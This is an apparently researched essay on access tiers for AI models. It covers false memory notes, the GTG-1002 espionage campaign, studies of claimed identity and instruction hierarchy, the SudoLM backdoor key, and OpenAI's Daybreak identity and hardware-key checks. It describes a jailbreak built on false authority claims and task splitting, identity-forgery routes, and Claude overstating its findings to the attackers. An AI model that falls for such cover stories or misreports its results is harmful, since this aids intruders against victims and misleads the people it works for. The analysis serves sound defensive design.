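An audit will miss some false notes, so each note should also carry a provenance label recording where it came from. *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026) proposes a design for website sales assistants that stores each value with the message that supports it and whether the user stated it explicitly. The design requires that inferences not silently become confirmed facts and that unknown fields stay unknown. It is an untested specification, but the idea is easy to apply to stored memory. In the doctor example, the note would read "user stated in March that she is a doctor", and in June the model could identify this as only a claim. The software has to write the label itself, because a user who can dictate the note could otherwise dictate the label too.

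A label still works only if the model takes it into account. A safer design stores verified attributes in a separate account record that only the credential check can change, and the guardrail reads only that record when it sets the access tier. A false note in memory then can't raise a user's tier, although it may still affect how the model answers within that tier.

Verified and unverified entries should both expire. Each verified attribute needs a date by which the provider checks it again with the hospital or licensing body. An unverified note about someone's profession could lapse after a few months, which would limit how long a planted note keeps working.

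Users can also review what the assistant has stored. Microsoft 365 Copilot displays its memory as a list of saved facts, so an honest user may spot a note that an outsider planted. Review does not help when the account holder wants a false note to stay, so it should not be the only safeguard. Microsoft recommends protecting memory in several layers, including storage, retrieval and the model's use of it. Account holders should be able to correct or delete ordinary notes, but they should only be able to dispute the verified record, not edit it.

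## Unverified claims of authority

A user who wants an assistant to treat her as a doctor can say she is one in the same message that asks for drug information, without planting a note in the assistant's memory. In 2025, a group of attackers used a cover story of this kind to get a language model's help in breaking into real organisations.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025, named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, connected to ordinary open-source software for testing network security.

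Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. In Anthropic's shorter summary, they instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. Neither version mentions evidence for the claim or any check on it.

The operators also used a splitting attack, dividing each intrusion into small technical tasks. Tasks such as scanning a server are a normal part of a penetration tester's job, so they fit the operators' story and gave Claude little reason to doubt it. Because the operators used both tricks, the case can't show how much claiming the profession helped by itself.

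Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected usernames and passwords, and used those to reach further systems. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

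Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, but doesn't say which signal was decisive. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have sent by hand. In the ten days after detecting the attack, Anthropic investigated its extent, banned accounts as it found them and notified the victims. By the time the attackers' behaviour exposed them, their cover story had worked for long enough to let them into several networks.

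Some of that behaviour contradicted the claim that this was a defensive test. A penetration tester normally shows that she can reach a database and then reports the weakness. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and created a hidden account to get back in. Anyone who saw all those steps together would have had good reason to stop believing that claim. A single instance of Claude working on one fragment might not have seen enough, but the provider's logs covered all the steps.

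Outside security researchers were sceptical of the report. They questioned whether Claude had worked so independently, and complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that help other defenders look for the same attacker. The report also doesn't name any victims or give its evidence for blaming China. The day after publishing the summary, Anthropic corrected a claim that the attack had involved thousands of requests per second. These complaints about the attribution and the degree of autonomy are reasonable. The report's account of the cover story is easier to believe, because admitting that one had worked on its model is embarrassing for an AI company.

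Even a true claim would not have justified what the operators asked for. A penetration test is legitimate because the system's owner has agreed to it, and an employee of a real security firm has no right to break into a ministry that never hired the firm. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now considers documents that prove a person's profession, but these do not show whether the target agreed to a test. Evidence of permission from each target would have been much harder to fake, since the group would have needed about 30 false agreements.

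### Why a typed claim can change the answer

A language model receives a single sequence of text, with markers that separate the developer's instructions from the user's messages. If the service passes along no verified information about the user, "I am a penetration tester" is only text in the user's message, but the model still uses it to predict a suitable reply. In the text it learned from, doctors discussing a drug with colleagues get precise figures, while members of the public are more often told to ask a doctor. A stated profession can therefore change the answer even if nobody designed a rule for the model to believe it. This is often helpful, because a nurse and a worried parent need different explanations, but a false claim can change the answer just as effectively.

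Developers try to limit the effect by ranking instructions by source, so that the developer's system message should override the user's messages. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this ranking with pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as a minimum of ten sentences and a maximum of four. It combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict, in both directions, to make 1,200 prompts. The six models followed an instruction given alone between 75% and 91% of the time. But when the system message and the user disagreed, they obeyed the system message in only 10% to 46% of cases on average.

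For three of the models, Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing. The pairs were a chief executive and an intern (the authority test), the journal *Nature* and a personal blog (the expertise test), and a majority and a minority of experts (the consensus test).

| Model | System message over user | Authority | Expertise | Consensus |
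|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

Every model obeyed the higher-status source more often than it obeyed the system message. The paper concludes that models respond more reliably to familiar social hierarchies than to the artificial one between system and user. That may be right, but part of the difference could come from where the instructions were placed. Qwen strongly favoured whatever the user said, and putting both instructions in the user's message removed the disadvantage of being in the system message. If the labels had no effect, a model would follow each instruction equally often, which is at most half the time. Only the figures above 50% therefore show on their own that the label mattered, and these are all three for GPT-4o mini and the consensus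 figure for Claude.

Another result in the paper's appendix is more worrying for access tiers. When the prompt explained which instruction had priority and labelled both instructions accordingly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's obedience rose from 20% to 77%. It rose to 78% when the explanation was in the user's message. The position of the explanation therefore made almost no difference, even though anyone can type such an explanation into the user's message.

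Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, examined the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 120,000 similar prompts. From about the tenth of the model's 32 layers, a simple classifier could usually predict from this activity which instruction the model was about to follow. Conflicts between system and user had a different internal pattern from conflicts between people of different status. Zeng then measured how much each instruction pushed the model towards the first word of its reply. The majority's instruction had at least as much influence as the minority's in 71% of cases, but the system message had at least as much influence as the user's in only 6.5%.

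Zeng also tried to strengthen the system message by adding the internal pattern associated with social consensus. This made the model more compliant with instructions from any source, which suggests that developers can't simply transfer a model's deference to majorities over to the system message. These findings all come from one small model from 2024, and both papers studied formatting rather than dangerous requests. They are good evidence that a line of text can influence a model more than the channel it arrives through, but they don't measure how often a false job title gets a restricted answer today.

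### Measured effects of a claimed identity

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) studied how GPT-3.5's refusals vary with the user. They sent it more than 225,000 requests, each after a short introduction from an invented user, and kept only requests that the model had refused for some of these users and answered for others. GPT-3.5 refused conservative political requests 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal ones. For liberal requests, the rates were 68% for conservative users and 40% for liberal ones. The user's favourite American football team also affected how often the model refused, apparently because it inferred the user's politics from the team.

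Users' stated politics had no significant effect on refusals of requests for illegal or otherwise censored information, the category most relevant to access tiers. Age, gender and ethnicity did, with more refusals for women than for men. But refusal rates for these requests also differed significantly between two sets of introductions for users of the same ethnicity, so some of the apparent demographic effect may have come from the wording. The study tested no professions, and GPT-3.5 is now outdated, but the results still show that irrelevant personal details can change whether a model refuses a request.

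*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a newer audit of mental health advice, does test professions. It collected 35,055 model replies to the same cases told by a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. Models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers but only 66% of replies to clinicians, and 58% when clinicians asked about medication. Disclaimers that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice fell from 14% to 6%. Most of this is sensible, since clinicians gain little from being told to consult a professional, but a patient who claims to be a clinician is also less likely to get the warning she needs.

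A claim of authority can also make a model refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small models of the kind a court or law firm might run on its own computers. Opening a request with a claim to be acting for a lawyer or a supreme court significantly increased refusals in Llama, Gemma and Apertus, and the supreme court claim usually had the larger effect. In Gemma and Apertus, these polite claims caused more refusals than an explicit attempt to override the safety rules. The fourth model, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of 1,000 requests that made no such claim, and adding one made no significant difference.

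One possible reason is that developers train models on jailbreaks that often begin with a claim of authority, so the claim itself has become a warning sign. If so, attackers who lie about their jobs make models less helpful to honest professionals who state theirs. The result also shows that claiming a title does not always loosen a guardrail, and the direction of the effect seems to depend on the model and the field.

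The effect of a claimed professional title is hard to isolate. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measures whether models accept false medical statements from users in different roles. Its layperson has "read online" that the statement is true, while its physician vouches for it as a board-certified doctor. The role and the apparent quality of the evidence change together, so a model might be responding to either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) keeps the question fixed and varies only a short introduction from a patient, physician or researcher. But its questions are all harmless, so it can detect changes in length and safety warnings but not whether a title gets the model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse.

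None of these experiments tests whether a claimed security or biology credential gets a current model to answer a request it normally refuses, which is what a provider of access tiers most needs to know. A simple experiment could start with the questions that Brown and colleagues selected because strong models refused them. Researchers could send each question with no claim, with a plausible claim and with an implausible one, and compare the refusal rates. They would also need to test long tasks, because the GTG-1002 operators kept up their story over many requests.

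### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models to follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. Authority therefore depends on the channel a message arrives through. A line in the user's message that claims to come from the developer or OpenAI has only the authority of a user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues against letting models choose which instructions to obey based on what the company thinks is good for society, because that would make OpenAI the judge of moral questions on a very broad scale.

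The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude suggests that, since Claude usually can't check who is writing, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best across the whole group. A plausible reason can justify more help, but Claude should consider how much harm would follow if the reason were false. It should also be suspicious of messages that claim to come from Anthropic. Requests to relax its defaults call for more care than requests to be stricter, because somebody who lies to get a more cautious answer usually does little harm.

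The constitution also lets the business that deploys Claude tell it to trust users more than usual. A hospital might state in its system message that everyone using its assistant is a clinician. This is better evidence than a user's own word, because the hospital can check staff when they log in, and the provider knows which customer made the statement. But an attacker who opens a developer account can write the same system message, so the statement is only as reliable as the provider's checks on the business. It would also be false if the hospital gave patients the same assistant by mistake.

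Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, its models' overall compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that they improved at following the chain of command. These figures cover every kind of behaviour in the document, so they don't show how a model would handle a false job title, though they suggest that the results in *Control Illusion* overstate the weakness of current models. A model that departs from its rules in about one test case in eight is still unsafe as the only check on a dangerous request.

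### A mild request and a severe one

The reasoning about everyone who might send a message can be written as a simple comparison. Let p be the share of senders whose claim is false and who mean harm, B the benefit of answering an honest sender, and H the harm from answering a dishonest one. Answering does more good than harm when

(1 − p) × B > p × H

Suppose a user who says she is a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult. The figure is on the packet, so refusing would hardly prevent a liar from finding it. If 10% of senders are dishonest, B is 1 and H is 2, the expected benefit is 0.9 and the expected harm is 0.2, so the model should answer. It should probably answer even if the user doesn't claim to be a nurse. If the conversation contained signs of self-harm, H would be much larger, and the model should respond to those signs instead, whatever job the user had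 stated.

Suppose someone who says he is a virologist asks how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and the harm from answering a dishonest sender (H) is 1,000,000 times the benefit of answering an honest one. Even if only one sender in 10,000 is dishonest, the expected harm is about 100 times the expected benefit. Answering is worthwhile only if fewer than about one sender in a million is dishonest. A typed sentence can't justify that much confidence, and a certificate probably can't either. An honest virologist loses something when the model refuses, but he can still turn to his colleagues, laboratory and biosafety committee.

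The values of B and H are invented and people will disagree about them, but the two cases are so far apart that no reasonable values would reverse either answer. Most security requests fall between them. A user can also defeat the comparison by splitting a task into several requests, because H looks small for each one if the model judges them separately. The model or the provider has to judge H from what the requests could add up to, and reconsider the user's claim of authority as the work continues.

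A claim can also be weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose 10,000 people send a security request and 100 of them are malicious. If 30% of the honest people mention their profession and 90% of the malicious ones invent one, then 2,970 honest people and 90 malicious ones make the claim. Malicious people are 2.9% of this group, compared with 1% overall, so in this example stating a profession should slightly raise suspicion. The figures could easily be different in a field where honest users always explain who they are, but malicious users will copy any claim that works.

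The rule suggested for stored notes also works here: an unverified claim can affect the style of an answer and its routine warnings, but not the access tier. The self-described nurse can get an answer in technical vocabulary, while the self-described virologist is told how to get verified. Honest professionals lose some time under this rule. It also leaves some risk, as the missing warnings in *Curbside Chatbots* show, so warnings that affect a patient's safety should stay in the answer whoever seems to be asking.

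### A secret in place of a claim

If a model can't judge whether a claim is true, a developer could train it to respond to a secret that only authorised users have. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a key made of ten random tokens, the word fragments a model processes. The key has no meaning and is very unlikely to occur by chance. It is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here the developer installs one.

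Training uses pairs of replies to the same question, one preferred and one rejected.

| Question | Key | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Present | Full answer | Refusal |
| Restricted | Absent | Refusal | Full answer |
| Public | Absent | Full answer | Refusal |

The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

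−log σ(β × (log r₁ − log r₂))

Here, r₁ is how many times more likely the preferred reply has become, and r₂ is the same ratio for the rejected reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply becomes ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the loss with β at 0.1 falls to 0.49. Since the preferred reply to a restricted question depends on the key, the model can reduce its loss only by learning to respond to the key.

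Liu and colleagues tried this on three models from the Llama family. One experiment restricted all medical questions, using about 7,300 exchanges from an online forum. In the other, the models first learned facts about 200 invented authors, and the researchers then restricted the facts about 20 of them. With the key, the medical answers were about as good as those of a model that had received ordinary medical training, and the method had little effect on general ability. The paper reports over 99% accuracy in giving or withholding medical answers, and between 95% and 98% for the invented authors.

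Accuracy is misleading in the second experiment because most of the questions were public. The published figures fit a test with 3,600 public questions and 400 restricted ones, with each restricted question asked both with and without the key. The share of restricted questions that the models answered without the key can be calculated from precision and recall.

| Model | Medical questions | Facts about invented authors |
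|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.75% | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 11% |

The models were evidently better at withholding a whole subject than selected facts within one. But an access tier for biology would need to withhold protocols for dangerous pathogens while answering ordinary questions about similar organisms. An 11% leak rate would be far too high for that, particularly if an attacker could rephrase a question and try again.

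Liu and colleagues also tested wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length, and the models refused every time. They conclude that only an exact match works. The test doesn't establish this, because a random wrong key has almost nothing in common with the real one. If a model responded even partly to a key with nine correct tokens, an attacker might find the rest step by step. The test also leaves out jailbreaks, which need no key.

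A leak is a more likely problem than a lucky guess. The key works for anyone who has it, so one careless user can open the restricted material to everyone. Since all authorised users share the key, the provider can't tell who leaked it. A stolen API key causes similar trouble, but the provider can cancel it by changing a database entry. The model learns SudoLM's key during training, so replacing it means training the model again to accept a new key and ignore the old one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed key is inflexible and that a single key allows only two levels of access.

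A provider could keep the key on the server instead of giving it to users. After authenticating an approved user, the service would add the key to the system prompt, remove any copy that appeared in the user's messages, and block replies that repeated it. To revoke a user's access, the service would just stop adding the key for that account. But access would once again depend on the account, so anyone who stole an approved account would get the same access. The trained refusal would still be useful as a second barrier if the service sent a restricted question to the model without checking the user's tier.

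Later designs address some of these limits. The role-aware models described earlier allow more than two levels, although they need protection against false claims when the role is given as text. A provider could use Wybitul's untested module for restricted knowledge to withdraw one person's access immediately without retraining, which would fix SudoLM's worst practical weakness.

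## OpenAI's Daybreak: checking identity and tying access to a hardware key

SudoLM's shared key shows that a user has the right secret, but not who the user is. Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, checks an applicant's identity before approving the account. It now also requires individual members to register a physical security key, so that whoever logs in later is probably the person it checked.

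### From a pilot to Blue and Red

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it considered its most capable yet in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security, individuals could verify their identity automatically, while organisations that wanted more permissive models needed a limited partnership. In its announcement, OpenAI predicted that many models with similar skills would soon be widely available, some free to download, and said it wanted defenders to get its best models first. If that prediction is right, keeping attackers out of one company's tier mostly delays them, which still helps if defenders use the time to repair their software.

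In April, OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can analyse compiled software without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets to use them. Two days later, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The identity check matters more under this approach. Wrongly approving an applicant does little harm if the model refuses dangerous requests from everyone, but much more if the model refuses approved users less often.

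By June, OpenAI was calling Trusted Access the "governance model" for Daybreak, its suite of security products. The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, launched in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. SiliconANGLE reported that Blue was for work such as scanning code, testing patches and examining malware, while users needed Red to find out whether attackers could exploit a newly discovered flaw. A penetration tester would therefore often need Red.

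In late November 2026, OpenAI listed these permissions:

| Models | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
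| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, only for customers who already had access |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception in the second row is for Blue users whose organisation has Red approval. They also get reduced refusals on those three models, so an employer's Red approval can expand what an employee may do.

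Most of the newer models require Red. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, so the boundary will probably keep moving as models age. Requiring Red for newer models seems a sensible way to limit the damage from mistakes, because a malicious applicant who passes the individual check gets reduced refusals only on older or less capable models.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Red is for businesses and other organisations, although a few individuals have it as an exception. Governments apply by a separate route, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which probably favours well-known researchers over beginners, even honest ones.

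### Switching it on for each request

Approval takes effect only when the user turns Daybreak on for a request. In an organisation, an administrator must first enable it for particular people or API projects. The user then turns it on with a setting in the API request or a switch in OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, which is off by default. Older models are a partial exception because they keep their previous behaviour in products that have no switch.

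An approved engineer who asks for help with a spreadsheet therefore gets the ordinary guardrail. If the spreadsheet contains hidden text meant to steer the model into an attack, the model's usual refusals still apply. The switch also records when a user asked for looser treatment, which could help someone investigate misuse later. The switch doesn't stop a thief, who can turn it on as easily as the owner can.

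Even with Daybreak switched on, a separate safety system may block a request, slow it down or send it to another model, and the model may still refuse. OpenAI warns that changes to a project's permissions can take up to 15 minutes to apply. A company that discovers its API key has been stolen should therefore cancel the key rather than rely on switching Daybreak off.

### What the identity check looks at

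Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the check on individuals. Persona, an identity verification company, runs the process, which includes a government identity document, know-your-customer checks like those banks run on new clients, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

In a typical remote check, the applicant photographs an identity document and takes a live selfie. Software compares the two and tries to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Device signals can add evidence that the pictures don't contain, such as signs that someone has tampered with the phone or already used it to submit forty applications.

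OpenAI makes the final decision, so an applicant can pass Persona's identity check and still not get access to the tier. A genuine passport doesn't show that its holder works in security. Anthropic asks for evidence of security work in its programme, which the next section covers.

For businesses, the form is longer but the identity check seems fairly light. In OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian edition of its application page for businesses, the company tells the person submitting the form to expect a short check of a government identity document and a request for basic business information. OpenAI may ask for more before or after approval. The business also has to describe its planned use and accept contract terms, under which:

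- a false statement on the form, or failing to report a change, is a material breach of contract;
- the business may not share its approved accounts and API keys with outsiders;
- it must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone else is using them;
- it must cover the cost of third-party claims if anyone uses them in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply.

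These terms give a real company strong reasons to be careful, but they would do very little to deter a criminal who applied through a shell company with no assets.

### Forged documents, faces and video

An attacker who wants to pass under another name can falsify different parts of the identity check. He might present a false document that carries his own photograph. His face will match the photograph, so only the document check can catch him. He might instead use someone else's genuine document and imitate its owner with a mask, a printed photograph or a video played on a screen. Because the document is genuine, the camera check has to catch him. Finally, he might bypass the camera and feed false video, perhaps generated by AI, directly into the data that the service receives. Checks for masks and screens may miss this because there is no mask or screen to detect.

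| Attack | What has to catch it | What NIST's 2025 guidelines ask for in remote checks |
|---|---|---|
| False document | Document validation | Confirm that the document is authentic, and compare its details with a reliable source |
| False face before the camera | Detection of masks, photographs and screens | Let through fewer than 7% of such attempts |
| False video in the data stream | Controls on where the video came from | Take technical measures to confirm that it came from a real camera, and look for signs of manipulation |

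NIST divides identity proofing into three assurance levels. The first provides basic confidence that the person exists and is the applicant, and aims mainly to stop low-effort attacks on a large scale. The second requires stronger evidence and should resist simple forgeries and stolen documents. Both levels allow remote checks. The third requires an on-site session with a trained agent and the collection of a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image. An attacker must then present their face and document to equipment they don't control, which makes fake video much harder to use.

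OpenAI doesn't claim any of these levels for Daybreak on its help pages. A check that an individual completes alone at home can't meet the third level, which NIST designed to counter the more advanced forgeries. A state-backed group like the one behind GTG-1002 could presumably afford such forgeries.

The best measurements of document checks are the Homeland Security results described earlier, in which one system accepted 13.8% of the fakes. An attacker needs to defeat only one of the two checks and can choose the weaker. Someone using a false document with his own face has to defeat only the document check, while someone using a stolen document has to defeat only the camera check. Multiplying such a rate by the 7% limit for false faces, which gives about 1%, would therefore understate the share of attackers who get through.

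None of these figures measures Persona's system as OpenAI uses it. The know-your-customer and device checks may catch some forgeries that a document scanner misses, but they may also lead to more refusals. An independent test of the whole process, from application to approval, would be much more informative than combining figures for separate checks.

### Why a signed credential is harder to forge

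Software can't easily tell from a photograph whether a driving licence is genuine, but it can check a digitally signed credential by verifying the signature mathematically. Many passports have a chip containing signed data, and some governments issue driving licences as signed files on a phone.

The signatures on stored conversations, described earlier, used one secret key for both signing and checking. Here, the issuer signs with a private key and publishes a separate public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to create them.

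A toy version uses small numbers. The issuer publishes 3 and 33 and keeps 7 secret. It reduces the contents of a licence to a short number, say 5. To sign the licence, it raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check the signature, an identity service raises 14 to the third power, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the licence's number.

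Suppose a forger changes the name, and the altered licence reduces to 6. The old signature still gives 5, so the check fails. He needs the signature 30, and the normal way to calculate it requires the secret key, 7. He could find that key in seconds with numbers this small, but real keys are so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

The photograph is part of the signed data, so a forger can't replace it with his own. If the service checks the signature instead of just accepting a picture of the card, this prevents the first attack in the table, but not the two attacks on the camera.

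A copied licence file would still have a valid signature, so a good design also gives the phone or chip its own private key. The service sends the device a new random number to sign, and someone with only a copy of the licence can't sign it.

Some problems remain even if the cryptography is perfect.

- A corrupt or deceived issuer can sign false information. If a clerk takes a bribe, or accepts a false birth certificate, the licence is wrong but its signature is valid.
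- The holder can lend the credential. Someone who hands a friend an unlocked phone has given away everything that the signature check tests, although comparing a live face with the signed photograph makes this harder.
- The issuer may withdraw a credential after signing it. The old signature still passes, so the service has to consult a current list of withdrawn credentials, or accept only ones that expire quickly.

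Many people also lack a signed credential or a device that can read one. If a provider still accepts photographs of documents from them, a forger can submit photographs too. The provider could ask for more evidence from everyone who submits photographs, but honest people from countries with older documents would then have to do most of the extra work.

### A key that cannot leave the device

Identity proofing happens only once, so it can't stop a thief who later learns the account's password. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a stricter login setting that the company now requires for individual members. The setting replaces passwords with passkeys, which are private keys used to sign in.

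The login uses the same type of signature as the licence. When the user registers a hardware key, it creates a private key and a public key and gives OpenAI the public one. At each login, OpenAI sends a new random number, the hardware key signs it, and OpenAI checks the signature. An old signature can't be reused because the next login uses a different number. The browser also adds the website's address to the data the key signs, so a signature collected by a fake login page won't work on the real one.

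OpenAI's hardware-key rule requires at least one passkey to be stored on a physical key that supports FIDO2, an industry standard for passkey logins. An ordinary passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager, which may copy it to the user's other devices, doesn't meet the rule. The private key must also be impossible to export, so malware on the user's laptop can't copy it and send it to someone else.

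OpenAI needs evidence that the key is on such a device, because a program on a laptop could create a key pair and falsely identify itself as a hardware key. Attestation provides that evidence. During registration, the device sends a signed statement of its model, and OpenAI checks the signature. The user may have to let the browser share this information. OpenAI can also use attestation to exclude particular products, and it currently rejects the TrustKey T110 and T120.

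Attestation identifies the model of the key, not the person holding it, so a member can still lend her key, or register a second one and give it to a friend. A later section covers genuine members who pass on their access.

The rule also doesn't require every login to use the hardware key. OpenAI asks for two secure sign-in methods, and the second can be another eligible passkey. Its general guide to the setting lists a passkey combined with a hardware key as a valid setup. If logging in with the second passkey also gives access to Daybreak, someone who took over the password manager that stores it might not need the hardware key. OpenAI could close this gap by asking for the physical key whenever a user switches Daybreak on. It could remember that check for the rest of the working day to make the extra step less annoying.

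Malware can also take over a session after the user logs in. The stricter setting shortens sessions, sends an alert at each login and lets users review their active sessions, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### Losing the key

Account recovery is often easier to attack than login. A criminal who controls someone's email or phone number can request a reset code and bypass the passkey. Advanced Account Security therefore turns off recovery by email and text message. A user who has lost every sign-in method needs a recovery key saved in advance and, according to OpenAI, must wait 48 hours after entering it to complete the recovery.

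If a thief has stolen the recovery key, the two-day wait gives the real owner time to notice. It also delays a researcher who loses her keys during an intrusion. A second hardware key, stored somewhere else, avoids the wait. Support staff can't remove the setting or add a new sign-in method, so an attacker gains nothing by deceiving them. But a user who loses all her keys may lose the account permanently.

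Starting account recovery doesn't itself remove the user's tier, but an account that no longer has a qualifying hardware key can lose Daybreak approval. The user then has to pass the identity check again to get it back. This is one of the better features of the design, because a thief who replaced the owner's hardware key with a software passkey would risk losing the access he wanted.

### Organisations have different rules

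The published hardware-key rule applies to individuals. In April, OpenAI allowed organisations to attest instead that their login systems resist phishing, and it now handles their security in a separate onboarding process. The most permissive models are in Red, which is almost entirely for organisations, so the hardware-key rule doesn't cover most of the accounts that can use them.

Software that uses the API usually identifies itself with an API key, and a hardware key doesn't protect an API key that a programmer has accidentally published with her code. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that requests come from an approved internet address, so a thief would have to send requests through the customer's network as well as steal the key. That is a considerable obstacle, and the check would be worth extending to other Daybreak projects where the customer's addresses are stable enough.

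### The deadlines of June, September and October

OpenAI has published several dates for its login requirement, and the requirement itself became stricter along the way.

| When OpenAI published it | Who it applied to | What they needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2026 | Individuals using the most capable and permissive models | Advanced Account Security, with software passkeys allowed | 1 June |
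| August 2026 | Individual Daybreak users | Advanced Account Security and a physical key | 1 September |
| Later in 2026 | Existing individual users | An eligible plan, Advanced Account Security and a physical key | 1 October |

OpenAI itself gave the September 1 date in its August guidance, and Yubico (2026), which makes security keys and sells a set of them with OpenAI, announced on September 1 that the requirement was taking effect. Most likely, the rule began that day and OpenAI gave existing members another month to comply. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in its later guidance. The deadline for existing individual members is October 1, and Biometric Update reports that those who miss it keep ChatGPT but return to the standard tier.

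The requirement created a problem for members with enterprise-managed work accounts, which can't use Advanced Account Security. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a member since mid-April says he couldn't use the setting with his work email address. He says Support suggested a personal address, so he opened a new account, passed Persona's check and was then refused. A check for duplicate enrolment might well have caused the refusal, since he already had an approved account, but the post doesn't establish this. Any provider that makes members change accounts should let them transfer their approval.

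### The accounts that lost Blue in August

On 19 August 2026, members began reporting on the same forum that their Blue access had disappeared. Several had received no warning, and the application page now prompted them to start verification over. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. It later explained in its help pages that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts, and it apologised.

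OpenAI hasn't said how many people lost access. The thread contains more than a dozen posts about lost access or failed attempts to restore it, but some may be by the same people, and most of those affected may never have posted. One member was approved on 11 August, another lost access after one day, and a third had been in the programme for more than a month. The fault, whatever it was, apparently affected approvals granted over several weeks.

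It is unclear from OpenAI's explanation whether the process had approved people it should have refused or had failed to record checks that honest members had passed. Neither OpenAI nor the members reported any misuse of the affected accounts. The incident is therefore evidence that the process can fail for many users at once, but not that attackers exploited it. If the fault let some applicants skip a check, OpenAI was right to ask everyone affected to verify again, and leaving their access in place until they did would have been risky.

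The second verification caused more trouble. Some members couldn't start it, and others completed it but were told they were ineligible. The longest-standing of the three, who also started a thread called *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), wrote that Support had confirmed the fault, told him to apply again, and then said it could neither restore his earlier result nor change the new one. Others reported being locked out after three failed attempts. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since OpenAI had promised only to review applications under its current requirements. But people who had lost access through OpenAI's mistake were using up limited attempts on a process that several of them described as broken.

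### Researchers refused after passing the check

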